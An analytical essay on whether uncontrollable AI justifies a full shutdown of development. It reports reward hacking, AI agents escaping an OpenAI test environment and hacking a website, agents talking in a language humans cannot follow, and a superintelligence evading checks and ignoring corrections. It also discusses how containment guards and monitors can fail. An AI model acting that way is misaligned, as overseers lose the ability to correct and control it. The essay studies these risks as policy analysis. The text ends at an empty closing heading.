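# If AI cannot be controlled, must it be shut down? The argument from uncontrollability to a full halt, and where it fails

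## What do "cannot be controlled", "slowdown" and "shutdown" mean?

The largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, openly aim to build computer systems that do almost all mental work better than people. Many researchers, and the heads of some of these companies, fear that humans will lose control of such systems. Control means that humans can direct, correct and switch off an AI system, even when it would otherwise act differently. Some people go further and believe that humans cannot control an AI that improves itself. Critics reply that anyone who believes this should demand a shutdown of AI development, because a slowdown only delays the disaster. Whether this argument succeeds depends a good deal on what its terms mean, and people on every side have used them loosely.

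### Why people fear losing control

Engineers train an AI model by adjusting it repeatedly until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and the result may tend towards outcomes that nobody wanted. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims match what its developers or users intend. An "aim" here can simply be the outcome that the system's behaviour tends to bring about. A system whose aims differ from what was intended is misaligned. Mild cases are common. One kind is "reward hacking", in which models find shortcuts that satisfy the objective they were given. The computer scientist Diyi Yang described it at a Stanford panel in September 2026, as Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* reports.

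In a weak system this is a nuisance, since people notice the fault and correct it, but the worry grows as systems become more capable. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task, would presumably also be better than them at getting round human checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, this requires systems that are capable enough to undermine human control and have a propensity to use their capabilities that way. When the report appeared in February 2026, AI systems showed early signs of these capabilities but not at the level required, and experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

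AI may also come to do the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) described its full form as a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and added, "We are not there yet." By May 2026, the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its own software, though humans were still much better at choosing the goals. Misalignment is rare in present models, but Anthropic worries that if each model builds the next, a small fault could carry over from one to the next, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that not everybody thinks this is near. In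 November, the policy writer Anton Leicht still treated the strongest version as an open question in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026).

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that AI "cannot be controlled" may mean any of three things.

(a) On this reading, no method of control could ever work, because something about minds far abler than human ones rules it out, just as no funnel could fit two litres of water into a one-litre bottle. Few people in the policy debate assert anything so strong. The blogger Scott Alexander came near it when he set out the case for stopping AI altogether, in which an AI might be so dangerous that even testing it on a regulator's computer could end in catastrophe (Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*). But that claim is about testing an AI after it has been built, and leaves open whether people could know that a design was safe before they ran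 it.

(b) No known method works, though one may be found later. A doctor in 1930 could do little for a patient with blood poisoning. Alexander Fleming had noticed the effect of mould on bacteria two years before, but nobody seriously tried to turn that observation into a drug until 1939 (Grace, 2022, *Let's think about slowing down AI*). The infection later became treatable. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants AI development to stop, make this kind of claim about superintelligence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they write that the field has "no robust means to steer and control" such systems, and they think that finding the means could take decades of research.

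(c) Known methods cannot keep up at the present pace. A teacher who can mark thirty essays well in a night falls behind if sixty arrive. Anthropic already has a small version of this problem, since Claude now produces code faster than the company's engineers can review it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that self-improvement, "left unchecked", could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI.

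People switch between these claims, sometimes within a sentence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His remark would be close to (b) without the words about speed, but they bring it closer to (c) because they leave room for going on more slowly. The Indian magazine Down To Earth, in *The AI Slowdown debate is back* (2026), presented both readings when it asked whether AI is "out of control" or safety systems are "still playing catch-up".

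The slide matters because the weaker claims do not establish the strongest one. If no method could ever work, then no known method works, and slowing down will not make one work, but the reverse does not follow. An incident in which monitoring failed is evidence that the monitoring was inadequate, and perhaps that its designers had too little time, but it is very weak evidence that adequate monitoring is impossible. The three claims also call for different remedies. Delay does not help with (a) unless it lasts forever. It helps with (b) if researchers find a method in the time it gives them, and it directly addresses (c), which is a complaint about speed.

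### From slowdown to shutdown

The proposed remedies range from those that leave the most room for more capable AI to those that leave the least.

| Policy | What it allows | What it forbids | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Development of ever more capable AI at a deliberately reduced rate | Going faster than the set rate, or taking a step before the required checks | When governments or companies drop it |
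| Pause | Use of existing systems, and research on their safety | Training more capable systems | On a fixed date, or when a stated condition holds |
| Capability ceiling | Development up to a stated level of ability | Development beyond that level | When governments raise or lift the ceiling, if ever |
| Shutdown | Use of AI no more capable than today's | Developing anything more capable, anywhere in the world | No fixed date |

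Some AI companies prefer to call a slowdown "pacing", a word with no settled meaning. Leicht distinguished three ways to do it: giving AI development fewer resources, setting safety standards that a developer must meet before going further, and capping the amount of progress in a given period. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of the first. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy. It describes an illustrative company that spends 64 per cent of its computing power on making AI more capable and 19 per cent on serving customers. Under the proposed scheme, the share for making AI more capable falls to 19 per cent, the share for serving customers rises to 51 per cent, and safety work also gets more. The company keeps its computers and customers and continues to improve its models, but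 more slowly.

The clearest proposal for a capability ceiling is the *Statement on Superintelligence* of 2025, which the Future of Life Institute lists with some 134,000 signatures. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Anything short of superintelligence would stay legal. According to the argument for a shutdown, humans lose control of AI above a critical threshold of capability. A ceiling therefore protects people only if it lies below that threshold, and a ceiling set at today's level would be a shutdown.

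Barnett and Scher's "Halt" is a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without risking catastrophe. Because it includes a condition for resuming, it could also be called a pause, but it counts as a shutdown here because nobody knows how to meet that condition or when anyone will. The line between pauses and shutdowns has been blurry in the past too. Matthew Barnett, a different Barnett and a critic of long pauses, observed in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that some moratoriums on technology end quickly, as the 1974 one on recombinant DNA did, while others become indefinite bans.

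A slowdown and a shutdown also differ in what they require. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls halting progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps, once they are safe enough, "green-lighting". A shutdown needs only red-lighting while it lasts. If development continues in steps, or resumes when evidence supports it, someone whom rival countries trust must also judge when the next step is safe. Carlsmith expects this to be hard to set up without sharing secret algorithms.

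Press labels are an unreliable guide to where a plan falls on this scale. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, an international agreement under which AI would develop over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Axios' *First look* (2026) called it a "verified slowdown", and Semafor called it a "temporary pause". The group uses a different name, Plan S, for a shutdown.

### The 2023 letter and the meanings of "pause"

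Much of the confusion goes back to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

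In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute suggested measuring a model's power by the amount of computation used to train it, and conceded that the wider reforms it wanted would take longer than six months. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted certain recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for doing such research safely. The letter did not lead to a pause, and within a week of its publication the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that only a shutdown would be enough.

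Later that year a group of forecasters, researchers and activists, all of whom thought AI dangerous, held a debate on pausing it and found that they disagreed about what a pause was. Alexander sorted their positions into five. One, the Simple Pause, was the six-month pause the letter had called for. The organisers could find nobody to defend it, although many participants had signed the letter. Its critics pointed out that chips would keep improving during the six months, so progress would jump when the pause ended, and that less careful developers would use the time to catch up.

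The Surgical Pause is timed to answer those objections. Safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones, so the leading labs should stop just before AI becomes dangerous, and for about as long as their lead lasts. If China were two years behind, Alexander reckoned, the pause should last slightly less than two years. He acknowledged that the labs might not recognise the right moment or know the size of their lead. Under a Regulatory Pause, development stops until governments have an agency that examines frontier models much as the US Food and Drug Administration examines medicines. Development then continues as fast as the agency approves new models, which makes this position a pause followed by a slowdown. The Total Stop is a shutdown, which Alexander found hard to imagine lasting more than a few years, or perhaps a few decades with effort. Under No Pause, development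 continues without a halt.

So two people could both say in 2023 that they favoured a pause and still disagree about almost everything else, including whether AI development should ever resume. David Manheim, who had argued for the regulatory version, wrote afterwards that the misleading terms had surprised him most in the debate, and that many opponents were attacking something the supporters had not proposed.

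### Stopping development and switching off a machine

"Shutdown" has another ambiguity. Engineers use it to mean switching off a running machine, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses it in the same sense. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety-engineering paper, quotes the code's definition of loss of control, in which humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Shutting down AI development, however, means stopping people from building more capable systems, which need not involve switching off any existing ones. The Future of Life Institute stated explicitly that its pause did not apply to AI systems already on the market.

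Switching off an AI system and halting AI development can each happen without the other. A company can switch off a faulty model and keep training its successor, and a government can ban new training runs while people keep using existing models. Barnett and Scher's term "Off Switch" makes the two easy to confuse, because it refers to the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development on demand, not to a device on a machine. The two ideas are connected because part of the fear about advanced AI is that humans might try to switch a system off and fail, and those who want development to stop want it to stop before anyone builds such a system.

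### The question returns in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, though not to begin one yet (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September Amodei called for the slowdown itself, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it (Huamani, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Altman said that pacing does not mean stopping, and Amodei later called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland objected to that statement on behalf of the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

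## How does the argument for a shutdown go?

People were calling for a shutdown well before the AI companies began to talk about pacing. Yudkowsky made the best-known appeal in TIME in March 2023, in response to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. He thought six months was far too short because the danger comes when AI gets smarter than people, and nobody would be ready for that in half a year. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its main claim, as reported in The Decoder's *"If anyone builds it, everyone dies," researchers warn*, is that a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone on Earth, whoever built it.

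Advocates seldom set out their reasoning step by step. Written in full, it has four premises:

1. Above a critical threshold of capability, humans cannot control AI.
2. Losing control of AI would be catastrophic and irreversible.
3. Development at any rate above zero reaches the threshold in the end.
4. No benefit from AI is worth that outcome.

Therefore, development must stop before it reaches the threshold.

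The argument is logically valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject at least one of its premises. If humans cannot control AI above the threshold, and losing control is catastrophic, then crossing the threshold is catastrophic. If continued development will eventually cross it, continued development ends in catastrophe. And if nothing AI offers is worth that, people ought to stop development before it happens.

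On these premises, a slowdown delays the outcome but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the threshold lies 100 points above today's AI on some scale of ability. AI would cross it in five years if it gained 20 points a year, in twenty years at 5 points a year, and in a century at 1 point a year. The extra years would still matter a good deal to the people who live in them.

This arithmetic depends on two assumptions. One is that the rate of progress doesn't keep shrinking towards zero. If AI gained 20 points in the first year and half as much each year as in the year before, its total gains would stay below 40 points however long development continued, and it would never cross the threshold. So premise 3 is false for "any rate above zero" and holds only if the rate stays above some minimum. This barely helps defenders of a slowdown, because a schedule that keeps AI below 40 points for ever is effectively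 a capability ceiling.

The assumption that the threshold stays fixed matters much more. If researchers used the extra years to find ways of controlling more capable systems, the threshold would rise, and slow enough development might never reach it. Premise 1 rules this out only if it means that no method of control could ever work, which is the strongest of the three things people mean by "cannot be controlled".

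Yudkowsky and Soares think there is hardly anything to weigh in premise 4, though it looks like a value judgement that people might reasonably dispute. On the book's website, in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they answer the objection that AI offers great benefits by pointing out that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that has killed everyone. If the first two premises are true, that seems right about AI above the threshold. But AI below the threshold has real benefits that people would be alive to enjoy.

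### Why stop now rather than later?

The four premises establish a ceiling on AI capability, but they don't show that development must stop today. A rule that let companies continue to a safe distance below the threshold would satisfy all four. A shutdown sets the ceiling at today's level and so rules out advances that a higher ceiling would allow. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that people would miss the advances that come as AI gets smarter but is not yet smart enough to kill everyone. The four premises don't explain why people who want those advances should give them up. An advocate of stopping now has to add that the threshold is near, that nobody can tell where it is, or that no ceiling below it would hold.

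Those who think the threshold is near usually appeal to recursive self-improvement. In *Stop!* (2026), an open plea to AI developers, Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, fears that AI which rapidly improves itself could lead to models too powerful for anyone to understand, test or control. He wants development to stop before that step. Tam Hunt, who works on philosophy and neuroscience at the University of California, Santa Barbara, expected the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence to happen "essentially overnight" (Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*). If he is right, a company that reaches human-level AI has in effect already crossed the threshold.

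Hunt was writing before GPT-5 existed, and he wondered whether the jump had begun inside OpenAI. It had not, but the claim that the threshold is near is easier to defend now, since AI already writes most of Anthropic's code.

The claim that nobody can locate the threshold does not depend on a forecast. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the important thresholds might not be obvious, that nobody can calculate in advance what happens at them, and that a lab might "cross critical lines without noticing". He and Soares apply this to computer chips in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*. They would make it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, powerful AI chips that cost some $30,000 each. They do not try to work out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky because, they argue, everyone dies if the limit is too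 high, whereas a few people make less progress on interesting projects if it is too low.

This is a good reason to set a ceiling well below one's best guess at the threshold, but not yet a reason to set it at today's level, since the same reasoning would favour four chips over eight, and two over four. At some point the drawbacks of a lower limit outweigh the safety it adds, and that point depends on how likely the next models are to be dangerous. Someone confident that next year's models will be safe can accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares write about unequal mistakes and still want a higher ceiling than they do.

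One alternative is to watch for a warning sign and stop when it appears. *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (2026), by Noema Magazine editor Nathan Gardels, presents the choice as whether to "pace the frontier" or pull the plug. Gardels wrote it after AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment at OpenAI and hacked an outside website. He recalled an interview in which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said he expected AI agents to start working together, perhaps in a language of their own that humans could not follow. "Pull the plug," Schmidt advised. "Literally, unplug the computer."

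Schmidt's advice amounts to letting AI develop until it reaches a set level of capability, then unplugging it. One weakness of this policy is that unplugging one computer does not stop anybody from building another. Another is that there may be no clear signal to stop. Schmidt himself did not expect a single day on which everyone would realise that the moment had come, because abilities accumulate month by month. If he is right, that is a reason to stop early. Yudkowsky and Soares draw this conclusion in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. They reject merely keeping the option to halt later, because they doubt that the situation will get much clearer before it is too late.

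The remaining reason for stopping now is that people would not respect a higher limit. Yudkowsky and Soares consider what would happen if the world banned advanced AI everywhere except in one international research institute (*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*). The institute's leaders would have to refuse thousands of proposals, probably over decades, while scientists promised them vast wealth and a cure for cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the leaders would come to see approving research as their job. They conclude that people seem to tolerate at most three delays, citing the operators at Chernobyl, who went ahead with a test in 1986 after three earlier attempts, and NASA's managers, who launched the space shuttle Challenger the same year after three delays.

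The pressure they describe is real, but their evidence for it is thin. They chose two decisions that ended in disaster, while the many launches and tests that managers have called off a fourth time are little known. They also admit to being less confident about institutions than about AI. There is also a technical difficulty that does not depend on anyone's character. Governments cannot easily measure capability, so most proposals limit the computing power used in training instead. MIRI's *Summary* outlines one such proposal, a draft treaty that MIRI published in 2025. As programmers find more efficient methods, the same computing power produces a more capable model. A fixed limit would therefore allow increasingly capable models, which is why Yudkowsky wanted the limit to come down over the years.

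These problems also count against a shutdown, which is itself a ceiling that somebody has to enforce against the same temptations and improving methods. *If Anyone Builds It* would let people keep using ChatGPT and self-driving cars, and favours exceptions for medical AI that avoids "dangerous generality". Officials would have to decide which medical systems are too general while scientists promised them cures. A ceiling at today's level may well be easier to enforce than a higher one, since it requires fewer such decisions and leaves more room for mistakes. But an advocate of a shutdown has to show that the difference is large, not just that ceilings are hard to enforce.

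### A permanent ban or a halt until something changes?

How long the ban should last depends on what "cannot" means in premise 1. If it means that humans can never control AI above the threshold, the argument supports a permanent ban. If it means that they cannot control it yet, the argument supports a ban only as long as that remains true.

Yudkowsky, Soares, Hunt and Ralston all call for a stop, but none of them asks for a permanent ban. Yudkowsky's moratorium is "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or armies, but "indefinite" need not mean permanent. He wrote in TIME that humans could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, but that this would take precision, preparation, new scientific insights and probably a different kind of AI from today's. He added that researchers must get it right at the first attempt, because a failure would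 leave nobody to learn from it. The field had taken more than sixty years to reach the AI of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long.

The website for If Anyone Builds It says more explicitly that humanity should build smarter-than-human AI "eventually" and that alignment does not look "fundamentally unsolvable" (*Why would making humans smarter help?*). Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's AI researchers to alchemists trying to turn lead into gold. Physicists can now make gold by knocking particles out of lead atoms, but the alchemists were nowhere near knowing how and could not tell how far off they were. Yudkowsky and Soares think that humans are in the same position with AI, and that people who believe they have solved alignment will usually be wrong. They think the most promising remedy is to use biotechnology to make some humans smarter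 and give them years or decades to work on the problem, though they are unsure this would succeed and recommend trying other routes as well. Elsewhere they suggest that a delay of eighty years "might well be enough" (*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*).

Hunt comes closest to saying that AI can never be controlled. Relying on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, he wrote that there is no solution to the problem of controlling AI, and he asked what would follow if none ever came. His reasoning implies a permanent ban, but he called for a worldwide pause in developing large new models "while we hold a collective debate on AI safety". If no solution exists, a debate cannot produce one, so either the debate would have to end in a permanent ban or his premise is weaker than it sounds.

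Hunt denies only that there can be an airtight solution. He argued that any method will work only with some probability, and that a superintelligence would exploit the smallest hole. When he put this to Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, Leike replied that nothing in the real world is perfect and that methods are either "good enough" or "not good enough". Even Yampolskiy thought safety research worth something, and told Hunt that it might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Hunt's own guess was from one in a trillion to two in a trillion. All three agreed that certainty is out of reach, but they disagreed enormously about the odds. Hunt can get from "no method is certain to work" to "no method works" only by adding his claim that every hole is fatal, and he supports that claim with little more than the image of a spider's thread restraining Godzilla.

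Ralston instead argues from uncertainty. He grants that nobody knows whether advanced models would take control, but says that nobody knows how to align them reliably either. He concludes that developers must have "clear evidence" of safety before they go further. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could continue in the meantime. He hopes that a pause would give people time to find out "whether and under what conditions" they can safely work on more general AI. He is therefore asking for a conditional halt, though his "whether" leaves open the possibility that such work may never be safe.

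Someone must then decide when the condition has been met, and the advocates' own arguments make that decision harder. The *Statement on Superintelligence* relies partly on scientific consensus, but Yudkowsky and Soares remark that a plan still does not make gold even if all the alchemists agree on it. If they are right about how badly people judge such plans, a consensus of today's experts would not be enough, and the halt should last until both the methods and the people judging them have improved. But demanding proof beyond any doubt would in practice make the halt permanent. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a commentary on the statement, proposes a standard between these two, under which the risk should be very low before anyone builds superintelligence, "not zero, but far lower than it is now".

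A temporary halt also needs a way to end. In the discussion under *New report*, a post about MIRI's draft treaty, one participant expected that the treaty's governing body could relax the rules once developers offered credible safety cases. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Another participant asked whether this would simply return the world to Plan A, the managed slowdown. If an authority approves development step by step after the halt, both policies accept that humans may eventually build more capable AI. They then differ mainly in what has to happen before the first step and how strong the evidence must be.

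### What if a catastrophe is only possible?

An older argument for bans requires much less evidence than premise 1. Under the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental policy, governments should act against serious dangers before scientists have proved that they exist. In the principle's most extreme form, any chance of an activity causing a catastrophe, however small, is enough to justify banning it. By that standard, a ban would be justified if AI might be uncontrollable, even if nobody had shown that it is.

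The philosopher Neil Manson has compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is worth more than anything they might give up. Similarly, if human extinction counts as an infinite loss, a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs every ordinary benefit of AI. The standard reply to Pascal is that there might be other gods, including one who punishes people for believing in the first. The corresponding reply to the extreme precautionary principle is that the ban might also lead to a catastrophe. If both choices carry some chance of an infinite loss, the expected loss is infinite either way, and the principle rules out the ban as well as the activity.

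A ban on AI could go badly wrong. It could deprive humanity of a superintelligence that might help it survive other threats. *The perpetual technological cage* would accept some risk for that help if everyone shared in the benefits. *Slow down AI* (Matuschak, 2023) notes that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a ban, making the ban easier to break.

The gravest danger is war. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of a nuclear exchange. He later explained that he meant the risk of retaliation by the country attacked, and that he was not proposing that anyone use nuclear weapons first. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the precedent is little help in judging the risk of attacking a country that does.

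One reader, commenting under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an online post about the essay, wrote that the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99 per cent but was "absolutely insane" for those who, like the reader, put it below 20 per cent. To make the comparison more exact, let *p* be the chance of an AI catastrophe if development continues, *q* the chance that remains under a ban, and *w* the chance that enforcing the ban starts a nuclear war. If the war would be as bad as the AI catastrophe, the ban is worth it, roughly, when *q* + *w* is less than *p*.

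If *p*, the chance of an AI catastrophe without a ban, is 99 per cent, an imperfect ban that leaves a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe and adds a 20 per cent chance of war is still far better than no ban. If *p* is 20 per cent and the ban halves it, the same chance of war brings the total risk to 30 per cent, and the ban is a mistake. But if the chance of war is 2 per cent, the total is only 12 per cent, and the ban is worth it again. These figures are only illustrations, but they suggest that a person who thinks doom fairly unlikely can still favour a ban if enforcing it is unlikely to start a war. They leave out the benefits lost under a ban and the fact that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

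Yudkowsky calls the death of everyone the obvious result of building superhuman AI under present conditions, and expressly denies that he means a remote chance. The four premises also differ from Pascal's wager, since they describe what would happen rather than what might. But it is easy to slide from this argument into the wager. Someone who cannot show that AI is uncontrollable may ask whether the critic can be sure that it is controllable. The question is fair, and Ralston's whole case is built around it. However, it replaces premise 1 with the much weaker claim that humans might be unable to control AI, and the original conclusion no longer follows. Premise 4 compares the catastrophe only with the benefits of AI, and if the catastrophe is merely possible, it must also be compared with the dangers of a ban.

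### Which premises decide the matter?

People who fear losing control of AI disagree about premise 1, premise 3, and whether a halt is possible, a question the argument leaves out. They seldom disagree about whether losing control would be catastrophic or whether some benefit would make up for it.

If no method of control could ever work, safety research is wasted effort or, worse, encourages developers to go on building. But what researchers do during a halt matters a great deal if a method might still be found.

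Under premise 3, the speed of development affects only when the danger arrives. That is true if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, but it may be false if people lose control because their checks cannot keep up with development. In that case, the same level of ability could be dangerous if companies reach it in one year and manageable if they reach it in ten, and a slowdown would reduce the risk itself.

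Finally, concluding that development must stop helps only if somebody can stop it. Someone who accepts all four premises but believes that governments will never agree on a worldwide halt might support a slowdown, because a later catastrophe is better than an earlier one. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his proposal. He refused to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause, but wrote that it "would be better than no moratorium".

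## What supports the claim that advanced AI cannot be controlled?

The first premise of the argument for a shutdown is that humans cannot control AI above a critical threshold of capability. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody has built an AI that is clearly above that threshold. Supporters of the premise rely on a theorem about computer programs and on an argument about what control would have to mean. Since the summer of 2026, they have also been able to point to several cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, broke into the computers of real companies.

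### A theorem about containment

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argued that the nature of computing makes it impossible to contain a superintelligence. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published a later version in 2021. Their proof builds on a result from the 1930s by the mathematician Alan Turing. A program that counts down from ten eventually finishes, while one that searches for the largest whole number runs for ever. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. Turing proved that no such procedure can exist.

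Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a perfect guard for AI, a procedure that checks each program before it runs and blocks it if, and only if, it would harm humans. They prove that nobody can build one:

1. Suppose that the procedure exists. Given any program and any input, it always reports correctly whether running the program would harm humans.
2. Take any program at all and call it T. Write a second program that first runs T, sealed off from the world, and then harms somebody if T finishes.
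3. The second program does harm if T finishes. If T runs for ever, the second program never reaches the harmful step and does no harm.
4. Apply the procedure to the second program. If the result is "harmful", T finishes. If the result is "harmless", T runs for ever.
5. The procedure has now settled whether T finishes, and T could have been any program. It would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so the procedure cannot exist.

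The proof is sound. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, and that its input would be the state of the whole world. They conclude that nobody can compute whether it will do harm. By a related theorem, no general procedure can tell whether a program is superintelligent, so people might not know when superintelligence had arrived.

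This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The proof shows that no single procedure judges every program correctly, but people may still be able to judge a particular program, or a large family of programs built to be easy to judge. The paper uses as an illustration the "busy beaver" problem of finding which program of a given size writes the most symbols before it stops. No general procedure can solve this problem, and in 2016 nobody knew the answer even for one very small size, because nobody had managed to analyze about forty programs. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge solved the problem for that size, using different arguments for different programs.

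In formal verification, engineers write a program in a restricted form so that they can prove it does what it should. Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling as one use, but they think the technique is useless for superintelligence, because a machine that could help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. They may be right, but that is a judgement about engineering that the theorem doesn't support. A laptop can also run any program, and so can a patient person with paper, pencil and rubber, as Turing remarked in a passage that the paper quotes. If the theorem showed that superintelligence is uncontrollable, it would show the same about both.

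A guard can also be useful without being perfect. The theorem does not rule out one that sorts programs into "safe", "harmful" and "cannot tell", and blocks everything it cannot label "safe". Such a guard would let no harmful program through, but it would also block some harmless ones. How much useful AI it could clear is an open question that the theorem does not address, and the answer may be very little.

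A guard also doesn't have to decide whether a program is harmful before it runs. In the proof, all the harm comes from one clearly marked instruction. A guard could watch the program and block that instruction, making the program harmless without finding out whether T finishes. Real harmful actions aren't marked, and a superintelligence might be very good at making them look innocent, which is a serious difficulty but a different one from Turing's halting problem.

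Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They note that people run billions of programs without proof that a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet are confident for all practical purposes that it won't. They argue that the same confidence may not be justified for superintelligence, because programs that learn are harder to predict. This is reasonable, but it rests on experience with machine learning rather than on the theorem. They conclude from the theorem only that people cannot use one AI to guarantee that another carries no risk of catastrophe at all.

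The theorem also holds regardless of a program's speed or capability. It applied to the programs of 1950 as much as it does to today's, and a century of careful research won't change that. If the theorem were enough to show that AI is uncontrollable, every existing AI would already be uncontrollable, and there would be no critical threshold of capability.

### Safer AI, but never fully safe AI

Roman Yampolskiy, on whom Hunt relied, makes a broader case in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He limits the question to the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully control simpler programs, such as one that plays noughts and crosses.

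He distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because a workout would do them good.

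With each successive kind of control, the passenger has less say and the car uses more judgement. Yampolskiy thinks this leaves people with two bad options. If humans keep control, they may give orders that are ambiguous, contradictory or malicious, and an AI that carries them out is not safe. If the AI decides, people may be safe, but they are no longer in control. He concludes that people can hope for "Safer AI" at best, never AI that is 100 per cent safe.

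The cases in the middle seem less troubling than he suggests. If a car is heading for a rest stop and the passenger says, "No, stop here," the passenger is still in control as long as the car stops. The real danger is a car that ignores the correction, and the example doesn't explain why a clever car would have to ignore it. Malicious orders are also a real problem, but that problem is about who may give orders and who checks them. People already manage it, imperfectly, with missiles and banks.

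Yampolskiy also quotes an argument that building one AI and proving it safe would not be enough, because somebody else could remove its safety features, or build an unsafe rival, and spread the result too widely for anyone to recall. This is plausible, but it is about people failing to control one another. A shutdown has the same problem, since one developer who secretly breaks it could be enough to defeat it.

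Even if Yampolskiy is right that no advanced AI will ever be fully safe, the argument for a ban also needs the premise that people should not build such a system unless it carries no risk. By that standard, they should not build aircraft or nuclear reactors either. Yampolskiy applies it to AI because, he argues, the harm an AI can do grows with its abilities. Where the whole of humanity is at stake, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". People can learn from a plane crash and build better planes, but he expects them to get only one chance with a self-improving superintelligence.

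This is a good reason to accept very little risk. It is stronger than it first appears, because a superintelligence would presumably be around for a long time, so people would run the risk every year. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a century would be only about 37 per cent. If it were one in a million a year, that chance would be 99.99 per cent. Yampolskiy's argument explains why people should refuse the first risk but not why they should refuse the second. Both systems are "not 100 per cent safe", so that phrase cannot settle whether to build either of them. A ban wouldn't eliminate risk either, because enforcing it would be dangerous. The decision depends on how low the risk can go, which Yampolskiy's argument doesn't estimate.

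### What AI agents did in 2026

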